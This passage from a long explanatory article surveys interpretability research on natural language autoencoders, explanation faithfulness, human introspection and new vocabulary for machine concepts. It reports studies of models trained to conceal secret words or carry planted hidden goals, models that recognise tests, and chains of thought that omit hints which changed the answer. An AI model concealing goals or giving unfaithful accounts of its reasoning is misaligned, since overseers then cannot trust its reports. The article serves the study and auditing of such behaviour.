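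In principle, the reconstructor could help identify false claims, because deleting a true claim about the activation should make the reconstruction worse. The researchers tried this and found that deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Naming the wrong Korean king presumably still helps the reconstructor by indicating Korean history, so training does little to discourage it. The differences were too noisy for the test to establish whether any single claim is true.

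With further training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose, and the writing steadily got worse. These false-claim rates all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model represents or plans, which matter most to an auditor.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* examined how much the result depends on Claude's guesses in the warm start. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and tampered with the summaries. In one version, every summary ended with the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

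In another version, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false but related to the passage. An NLA trained on these summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on normal summaries. Only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which had been at 21% after the warm start. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, which may partly explain why even the normal NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's.

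Both kinds of description usually gave the last token correctly, which alone may account for much of the score. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that the text describes the activation faithfully.

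### Cost and coverage

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Once trained, an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The descriptions for a transcript of that length would come to 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, which would take 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

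Together, the descriptions are 500 times as long as the text the model read and wrote. Other language models can search and summarize them, but the summaries may introduce new mistakes.

Even a perfect description would cover only what the activation contains at one layer and one token. If we could apply an NLA to Euclid's program, we might learn that the program now holds 462 and 147, but not that it got there by taking a remainder, or why taking a remainder keeps the greatest common divisor the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently give no insight into the algorithms a model implements or how its representations combine across layers. The verbalizer is itself a large neural network, so it is hard to tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. Some of what an activation contains may also be impossible to put into words.

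### Whether the descriptions only restate the input

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A description of an activation is useful only if it contains *privileged information*, which they define as information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. If the description only repeats or interprets the input, we could have read the input instead.

Li and colleagues first examined a test that earlier researchers had used for Patchscopes and LatentQA, which consists of questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. Working from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA method answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38%. But Llama 3.1 8B also scored 64% when given only the input text and the question. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input from the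 activations. Answering from the reconstructed text was about as accurate as the LatentQA method on most kinds of question. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a method has recovered anything from the activations other than the input.

Next they invented people, each with a country of origin, a favorite food and other details, and trained the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer never saw these, so it could learn the details only from the target's activations. In one version the details suited the names, in a second the researchers shuffled them, and in a third both names and details were pure fantasy. The scores for country of origin were:

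| Version | Input text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details suit the names | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| Shuffled details | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Fantasy names and details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shuffling the details undermined the 72% result. The verbalizer had evidently been guessing a country from the sound of the name. In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught only the verbalizer about the fantasy people, so the target's activations should have held nothing about them. The LatentQA method still gave the "correct" favorite food 45% of the time. With ten or fewer possible answers, guessing could explain some of this but probably not all.

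The verbalizer may not have caused all of the failures. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the target's activations, which got only 18 to 38% of the details right. The details may therefore have been hard for any method to extract at that layer. The study also used models of about 8 billion parameters and came before NLAs.

Li and colleagues' objection also applies to NLAs, because their warm start uses summaries of the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored their NLAs on five tasks, including classification, and the scores improved with training. But they say a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so good scores on these tasks can't rebut the objection.

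The case studies provide better evidence. A reader of "carrot" and "grab it" might think of a rabbit, so the description alone could come from the input. The edit to "mouse" adds evidence that a matching direction in the activation affects the rhyme, though it tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. In the language cases, nothing obvious in the English prompt explains why the descriptions mention Russian in one transcript and Korean in another. The descriptions also correctly predicted the model's unusual response. If the verbalizer had the same faulty training as the target, it might have recovered the text and made the same strange inference, but it would still have revealed something about the model that a reader of the prompt would miss.

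The audit is harder to judge. The verbalizer started from the misaligned model itself, so it also had the invented Oxford study in memory. It could have recognized chocolate in a recipe from the activation and supplied the rest. An auditor might not mind, because the target has the same memory and the purpose is to find out what the target knows. But the description would then be wrong if it suggested that the target was using this knowledge at that moment. An NLA for a later layer provides evidence against this explanation, because it also started from the misaligned model but didn't mention reward models.

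### Describing the difference between two models

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) separates these possibilities more cleanly. The study used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, as in the party game Taboo. Each of four open models had 20 versions, each concealing a different word, such as "moon" or "salt".

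They gave the same prompt to the original model and to one of its versions, and at each token subtracted the original's activation from the version's. If the original's activation began (2, 5, 1) and the version's began (2, 5, 4), the difference would begin (0, 0, 3). Whatever the two models represent in the same way cancels out, including most of the prompt's content. The verbalizer then described the difference.

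The descriptions named the secret word for most of the versions. The prompts were on unrelated subjects, such as a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and never contained the word. The NLAs came from the original models, which had not learned any secret. The verbalizer could not have got the word from the prompt or its own memory, so the information must have come from the activations. For a few words, such as "book" and "song", a match was not evidence, because they appeared in the descriptions whatever the secret was.

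Subtraction makes sense only if the descriptions reflect arithmetic on the activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this first. If we take the activation for "France", subtract the one for "Paris" and add the one for "Baghdad", the description of the result should mention Iraq. For such analogies, the descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. Where descriptions of the third word alone ("Baghdad" in this example) never mentioned the expected word, descriptions of the result still named it 77 to 82% of the time.

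The secret word often appeared in the descriptions of activations at tokens that come before the user's message. These activations are the same for every prompt, so an auditor wouldn't need to design a prompt or have the model generate text. But the researchers counted a success if any of four descriptions contained the word, and an auditor who didn't know the word would have to pick it out from the rest of the text. For seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, 9.2% of the descriptions across all tokens contained the secret word. Further training, with a bonus for naming the secret words of six other versions, raised this to 35.8%. For a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, similar training raised it from 5.9% to 10.0%.

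An NLA can often be reused on a lightly retrained version of its model, which avoids training a new NLA. The FVE fell noticeably only for the largest of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B, by about 0.31 on prompts about the secret word. But the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on a version of that model with extensive further training on computer code.

A secret word is also an easy target, because it is a single common word that a description either contains or doesn't. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested a less definite target, using three models that others had trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent tried to work out from the descriptions what the training had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with NLAs and 1.80 when it could only question the models. It did better with activation oracles (3.18) and with a method that combines several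 simpler techniques for reading activation differences (3.55). The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the financial advice only in passing, so the agent mistook the genre for the main finding.

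## Whether a convincing account is a true one

The agent that graded those descriptions could read them easily, but they still led it to the wrong conclusion. An explanation can be easy to believe without being right, and researchers have separate terms for the two qualities.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process that produced a model's output.

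Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a program that learns to write explanations from ones people wrote. Suppose a lender uses one neural network to decide on loans and another to write letters explaining the decisions, and trains the second on old letters by loan officers. The second network learns which reasons officers usually give for refusing a particular kind of applicant. If the first network refused an applicant because of her postcode, her letter may still cite a missed payment, and she would have no reason to doubt it.

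An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. The model discussed earlier had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. "This patient is at low risk because she has asthma" would be a faithful explanation of its output, but a doctor would find it absurd. Yet the doctor needs this explanation most because it exposes the model's mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be worse than any other kind.

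We can't measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote doesn't work either, because the person describes how the model ought to decide. Either test would give the asthma explanation a low score.

We also cannot measure faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when a model is right about it, and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, so they would make better decisions with it, even though it would contain no information about which words the model had relied on.

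A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model itself. For example, researchers delete the words that a heat map marks as important and check whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that such tests rest on assumptions that researchers seldom state. At least one of these, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, is false in general. Euclid's algorithm and the method of prime factors always return the same greatest common divisor, but they compute it differently. Under this assumption, a method that correctly gave different explanations for the two algorithms would count as unfaithful.

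Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever produce a strictly faithful explanation, because an explanation only approximates the process and so will be wrong on some input. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or group of inputs.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical of plausibility. It treats persuasion as a possible goal of the explainer rather than a quality of the explanation, and concludes that building AI systems to give plausible explanations raises an ethical issue.

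### Reasons for a frog's moves

Other researchers have deliberately aimed for plausibility. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a network to translate a game state and a move in the arcade game *Frogger* into a sentence that a human player might have said. They state that these sentences need not reflect how a program chose the move.

Fifty-three adults then watched three robots make identical moves in a version of the game. One robot gave reasons of this kind, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, which one participant said "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

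For a later version, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, collected more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players, pausing the game after each move so that the players could explain it. They trained two generators on these reasons. One received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, which is about as much as a program needs to learn the game well, and the other received the whole board. For a move to the right, the first generator produced a reason about cars to the left and in front. The second produced one about a more central position leaving more time to react to cars from either side. The researchers asked 65 people which style made them more confident in the player's ability, and 48 chose the whole-board reasons while 15 chose the local ones.

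But human players made all the moves in this experiment. Participants judged a program's ability from reasons given for those moves, so there was no program decision that the reasons could be faithful to. If a program that received only the area around the frog had made the moves, the more popular reasons could have cited things it had no information about.

The researchers don't claim otherwise. They suggest adding technical explanations where accuracy matters, and see the spoken style as a quick way to help people who aren't experts. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) quotes one of them, Mark Riedl, on the match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, where commentators talked about what AlphaGo was thinking. "That wasn't how AlphaGo worked," Riedl says, but he felt the commentary was essential to understanding what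 was happening.

Commentary like this can describe the position on the board correctly even if it is wrong about the program. That is enough for a spectator, but someone who has to decide whether a self-driving car is safe needs to know how its program selects actions, because a plausible reason for one turn doesn't help them predict what the car will do at the next.

### What people know about their own reasons

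Ehsan and colleagues defend their approach partly by pointing out that people also explain their behavior without full access to its causes. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and say why they had chosen it. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

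In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

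Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. The best evidence is probably an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from a novel about a drunken mother who accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact. The other students, shown the description afterwards, predicted much the same effect. If people can give the same account without having experienced the influence, giving it doesn't require access to their own thinking.

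On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is also the obvious one. Nisbett and Wilson don't claim that people could never do better. They asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event. They concede that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

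Philosophers still dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. We should at least separate a shopper's report of her impression from her explanation of what caused it. If she says that one pair felt softer, she may be reporting her impression correctly even if she is wrong about its cause.

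Smith and Miller made a different objection in 1978, which Šekrst and Geld summarize in their paper on NLAs. The studies measured influences on groups, so they can't establish what any one person had access to. Some shoppers, for example, would have chosen the pair on the right even if it had been placed elsewhere.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% if every sign of noticing is counted, including what they said in interviews afterwards.

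Some of the reasons could not have been true. People who had chosen a blond woman might say they liked her dark hair, which only the other woman had. This is *confabulation*, a fluent claim about a process that nothing in the process supports. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones, so a listener could not have told them apart by those qualities. But other participants praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face, which suggests they still remembered something about their original choice.

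Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants had not noticed the swaps and kept quiet out of politeness. A quick choice between two strangers' faces may leave few reasons to remember, and people might do better with decisions they have thought about for longer.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) defends some verbal reports against this evidence. It argues that people can reliably report what they were paying attention to, especially if they say it aloud while working. Inaccurate reports arise when an experimenter asks about something people never attended to, because they then have to infer the answer.

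If someone merely agrees that she used subgoals to solve a puzzle, that is weak evidence that she did. But if she immediately lists several subgoals that suit the puzzle and fit the rest of her behavior, it is harder to see how she could do so without remembering them. According to Šekrst and Geld, a later analysis of 94 studies supports part of this view. On average, just thinking aloud had no detectable effect on people's accuracy on a task, but telling them to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance.

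Ericsson and Simon accept Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people were no better than observers at identifying the causes of their own behavior, so the two views are compatible. A shopper can probably report which stockings she touched and what she noticed about them, but she can't remember being influenced by their position if she never paid attention to it.

### When a language model explains itself

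A language model will also give reasons for its answers if someone asks. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these reasons don't explain how the model works. To produce them, the model runs again and predicts a suitable text, word by word. In Sarkar's view, it can't draw on the weights, training data or activations that produced the original answer, so the text can't reflect them. He calls such texts *exoplanations* because they come from outside the process they appear to explain.

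He gives the example of New York lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in reputable legal databases.

Sarkar's argument shows that a model's explanation of itself isn't guaranteed to be faithful, but it doesn't quite show that a faithful one is impossible. When a model explains an answer later in the same conversation, its attention mechanism can draw on its internal states at earlier tokens, including the states that led to the answer. So some information about the process is available, whether or not the model uses it. A model might also infer its reasons correctly, as people do when the obvious cause is the real one.

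Sarkar thinks these texts are still useful if the system makes clear what they are. For instance, someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula usually needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. An explanation of the formula can be checked against the formula itself.

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, it can affect the answer, because a language model predicts each new word from all the text so far, including its own. If a model working out the GCD of 1071 and 462 writes "the remainder is 147", it can use that 147 in its next step, so the sentence may be part of the computation.

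We can test whether the model uses the written step by changing 147 to 148, as with Euclid's program. A model that uses the step should then answer 2. If it still answers 21, it either didn't use the step or corrected the mistake.

According to Šekrst and Geld, Lanham and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2023. They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the answer had not depended on the written steps. This is a natural reading of the results from shortened reasoning, but the results from inserted errors are more ambiguous, because a model that spots an error must have used the text in some way.

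A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer to C and the written reasoning supports C without mentioning the professor, the reasoning has left out the hint that changed the answer. Šekrst and Geld cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) for the finding that models act on biased hints their reasoning never mentions.

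These tests resemble the stocking study, but they avoid Smith and Miller's objection. Researchers can give one model the same question hundreds of times, with and without the hint, whereas they can't ask a shopper to choose again with no memory of the first time. The 2023 experiments show that such omissions happen, but not how often they happen in current models, because developers have replaced the models several times since.

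A chain of thought may therefore be only partly faithful. The model may have used every step it wrote but left out the hint that determined its answer. Šekrst and Geld argue that training does little to prevent this, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached them.

### Identifying an activation and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in NLAs, whose training rewards a description if a second model can rebuild the original activation from it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

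1. A description of an activation is faithful only if the role it gives the activation is the role that the activation actually plays in producing the output.
2. A text can identify an activation without correctly stating its role.
3. The reconstruction score rewards a text only for how well it identifies the activation.
4. Therefore, a high reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is faithful.

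The paper illustrates this with a description that an NLA might write, which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half *identifies* the state, and the second half *characterizes* it by saying what it does. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second half would not lower the score. Replacing the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

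Premise 1 mostly defines a term, and premise 2 is hard to deny. Šekrst and Geld compare it to a police lineup, where a witness who doesn't know what a suspect did that night may still describe him well enough for the police to pick him out.

Premise 3 is more open to dispute. In Anthropic's deletion experiment, true claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, so the score varies with truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. In their view, the score depends on closeness to the text, and true claims do best because they are usually the closest. The experiment also deleted only claims about the input text, so it didn't test any claim about an activation's role.

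Even so, premise 3 may be too strong. Suppose a model is planning to write the word "rabbit", and its activation differs from the one it would have if it had just read the word. The reconstructor could then rebuild the activation better from a description that mentions the plan than from one that mentions only the word, so the true account of the activation's role would score higher. This would happen only if the reconstructor had learned to connect the difference with the right words. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that a high score is some evidence that a description is faithful but can't establish it.

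An intervention tests a feature's role more directly. Šekrst and Geld's standard of comparison is an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the answer should have stayed the same.

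A reconstruction score might not capture this role. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation equally well from either "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State", which both refer to Texas. The two phrases would get the same score, but only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

The Dallas experiment is also limited because Lindsey and colleagues found the features in a replacement model, which they had trained to imitate the original but with parts that people can inspect. The features therefore belong to the replacement. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, and a replacement that badly misrepresented that model would probably have led to wrong predictions. The method also takes a lot of human work for every prompt, so researchers want one that takes less.

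The best evidence against Šekrst and Geld comes from the experiments where editing an NLA's descriptions, for example from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "reward" to "penalty", changed what the model did. That would be surprising if the words had no connection to what the activations did.

Šekrst and Geld accept the results but say that they don't support the reconstruction score. The new word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, but the researchers had to intervene, by steering the model and observing its output, to find out what that region does. A word that picked out the same region but misdescribed it would have scored just as well. The edit to "penalty" also doesn't settle whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs.

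This answer shows that reconstruction fails as a test of faithfulness, but it is a weaker objection to NLAs as a tool, because the NLA provided both the hypothesis and the means of testing it. Further interventions could also narrow down the possibilities. If the edit changed how the model represents the rules, the model should also answer differently when asked which numbers earn a reward, whereas an edit that only disposed it towards odd numbers would not change that answer.

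The evidence that models recognize tests has a similar gap. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the NLA's mentions of tests, as we would expect if the descriptions were right. But Šekrst and Geld point out that these mentions would also fall if the activation represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The experiments therefore show that the model represents some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that it believes it is being tested.

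### Conditions for accepting an explanation

Anthropic's researchers check NLA descriptions by other methods, but Šekrst and Geld object that this is hardest when it matters most, which is when a model may have developed a hidden goal by itself. Nobody knows the right answer in that case, whereas the researchers who audited the deliberately misaligned model knew it because they had planted it. Anthropic also described the method in its announcement as turning Claude's thoughts into text. A regulator who took this literally might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence.

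Šekrst and Geld therefore propose three conditions. The first, *independence*, requires a test that could prove a description wrong and that the verbalizer could not have learned to pass during training. In the example of "sorry" and "unfortunately", researchers could suppress the activation and see whether the model delivers bad news more bluntly. A description would be rated by how many such predictions came true, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. To limit the work, Šekrst and Geld suggest testing only a sample of the claims, for instance by editing a clause and steering the model with the resulting difference, as in the rhyme experiment.

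This is the most important of the three conditions because it is the only one that requires a test of what an activation does. But a failed test may reflect a weak intervention rather than a false claim, since about half of the rhyme edits failed even though the model had ended the original line with the word in the description. Edits also pass through the reconstructor, which was trained alongside the verbalizer, so the check is independent only because the result comes from the target model's behavior.

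The second condition, *reference*, requires that a description be about the activation and not merely caused by it. Suppose an activation appears whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might represent Texas, just those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Which of these the verbalizer outputs may depend partly on the summaries used at the start of its training. Šekrst and Geld recommend putting identifying and characterizing claims in separate fields, and marking the characterizing ones as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test.

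Separate fields for identifying an activation and describing what it does would make it harder for readers to mistake a high reconstruction score for support of the whole description. But the fields would not show which claims are true, and someone would have to sort the claims first. Even then, a claim can belong in both. For example, "The model is planning to end the line with 'rabbit'" helps identify the activation and also describes what it does.

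Under the third condition, *stakes*, people need better evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A researcher looking for ideas about what to study next can use an untested description, but an auditor should put one on record only after it has passed an intervention test. Šekrst and Geld also propose that developers publish how often an NLA's checkable claims are false, and that readers treat this rate as a minimum estimate of how often its claims about the model's processing, which they can't check, are false.

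We can reasonably suspect that the uncheckable claims are at least as unreliable as the checkable ones, but nobody has established this. Our estimate of their error rate also depends on which checkable claims we use. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong much less often about a text's theme than about its details. "The model suspects a test" is as general as a claim about a theme, so an auditor might start from the error rate for themes and assume at least a 36% chance that the claim is wrong. A claim that uncertain would justify a closer look at the model, but it wouldn't be enough to decide whether the company may release it.

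## Whether ordinary words can express what a machine computes

The word "suspects" in "The model suspects a test" could also mislead an auditor. People coined the word for something people do, and a model's state might resemble suspicion in only some ways. The auditor would then need a better word for the state, as well as better evidence.

### The vocabulary argument

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this problem is general. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

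1. Humans and machines divide the world into different concepts.
2. Existing words pick out human concepts.
3. To understand a machine, people must be able to refer to the concepts it uses.
4. Therefore, understanding machines requires *neologisms*, new words for concepts that existing vocabulary doesn't pick out.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume premise 1 but give examples of it. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised expert players, and the program may have been responding to a general pattern on the board that people had never identified. Even concepts that people and machines seem to share may differ. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which they called the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new label, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean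 by sentiment.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disagree with the objection that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. They argue that superhuman systems will widen the difference between their concepts and ours, because by definition we don't yet know how to do what those systems do. This doesn't quite follow, because a system can be superhuman without having any new concepts. Early chess programs relied on human chess knowledge and beat people by considering far more possible moves.

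The step from premise 3 to the conclusion is the weakest, because people can refer to a concept with a phrase when they have no word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but say the description could be long and cumbersome. If English had no word for "house", we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

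Doing without new terms can be seriously inconvenient. Suppose the definition of a new term uses two other new terms, each of which uses two more, and so on for ten levels. Defining the first term in old words would take 1,024 basic phrases, which nobody could keep in mind. Names for the intermediate concepts would let a reader treat each concept as a chunk, provided the reader used the names often enough to make them worth learning.

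A new word with a definition is still part of natural language. English acquired "doomscrolling" this way, and mathematicians acquired "cosine". The argument therefore counts against our present vocabulary more than against language itself. Sometimes the right word already exists, but nobody has thought to use it. The neuron for cats and cars seemed to need two unrelated labels until Cammarata noticed the V shape.

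### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tested a way of adding new words to a language model. A model stores an *embedding* for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token at the first layer. They added a made-up word with its own embedding and used it in prompts. For each prompt, they supplied one response with the quality they wanted and one without it. They then trained the model to favor the first kind of response, adjusting only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

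In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. A Gemma model never met these limits with "ensure" but met them much more often with the new word.

A second word stood for diversity. The researchers had Gemma repeatedly guess a secret whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within 10 guesses, and over 99% within 40. Gemma strongly favored 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

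Both words communicate a human concept to the model, which helps people control it but doesn't explain anything it computes. A third word was meant to communicate a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them, so that it meant "good" according to Gemma's scores. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, the model refused to give one. Refusals were often the responses it had scored lowest. The word had a modest effect on average scores, which were 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" responses and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

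In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model can explain such a word in English. They trained words for seven simple qualities, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model condense the replies into a description. To test the description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. This is an intervention on the input, so it tests more than whether the description sounds right.

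For each version, the table shows how much the model's behavior changed, as a percentage of the difference between its usual behavior and the training examples. A value above 100% means the model showed the quality more strongly than the examples did.

| Quality of the responses | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
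| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, descriptions in existing words did almost as well as the new words. This seems to be only weak evidence against the vocabulary argument, because the researchers had chosen qualities that English can already name. A harder case was a word for responses to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference response. People have no everyday concept for this. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Comparing that word with a good English description would be a better test of the vocabulary argument.

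The descriptions that worked on the model weren't always informative to people. The description of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to be either "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused" or unhelpful and brief, perhaps replying with a random word. The model gave many wrong answers when it followed this instruction, but a person reading it might not guess that the word being described meant "wrong".

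In an informal test, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked a model for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and one that it gave was "lack". When they asked the same model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym*. "Lack" is an English word, but an English speaker would have almost no idea what it means here. An explanation can therefore use only existing words and still rely on meanings that people don't share.

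### Concepts that people learn from examples

Some words are hard to define in other words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe the Korean *jeong* as an affection that develops only over time and can include hate, and say that translating it as "affection" doesn't do it justice. If people can learn a machine's concept only from examples, a new word for it would be useful only to those who had seen the examples. The explanation would then consist of the word and the examples together.

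Examples also leave room for misunderstanding, as when a neuron for European capitals looks like one for cities. To find out whether people have learned the right concept, we have to test them on new cases.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught concepts in this way in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They used AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activation space, and looked for directions that could account for a plan lasting several moves. Among the directions that met their conditions, they favored those that used few neurons, to keep irrelevant information out of each concept.

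They then kept only the concepts that contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games. Each concept also had to be teachable to another AI system that didn't already know it, and to help that system with a task. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. After trying the puzzles and studying AlphaZero's moves, all four were better at finding the moves that AlphaZero would choose.

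In one of the positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. English can easily express this plan, but "regroup on the queen's side" would be bad advice in many positions. The players had to learn from the examples when to follow it.

The study shows that people can learn to use at least some of a superhuman system's concepts without having names for them. Schut and colleagues say that communicating such concepts may require new language, but that they avoided the need by relying on champions' ability to generalize from positions. So premise 3 of the vocabulary argument may be too strong. Names would still help the players discuss the concepts, as "fork" and "pin" do for familiar tactics.

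The evidence is limited. Four players improved, but some of the gain could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style rather than from learning a particular concept. They could also have found the right moves without understanding why they were right, although their comments suggested that they understood the plans. And the researchers had already filtered out concepts they couldn't teach to another AI system, so the players' success doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Weaker players might not have learned even the concepts that passed the filter.

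### Addition by waves

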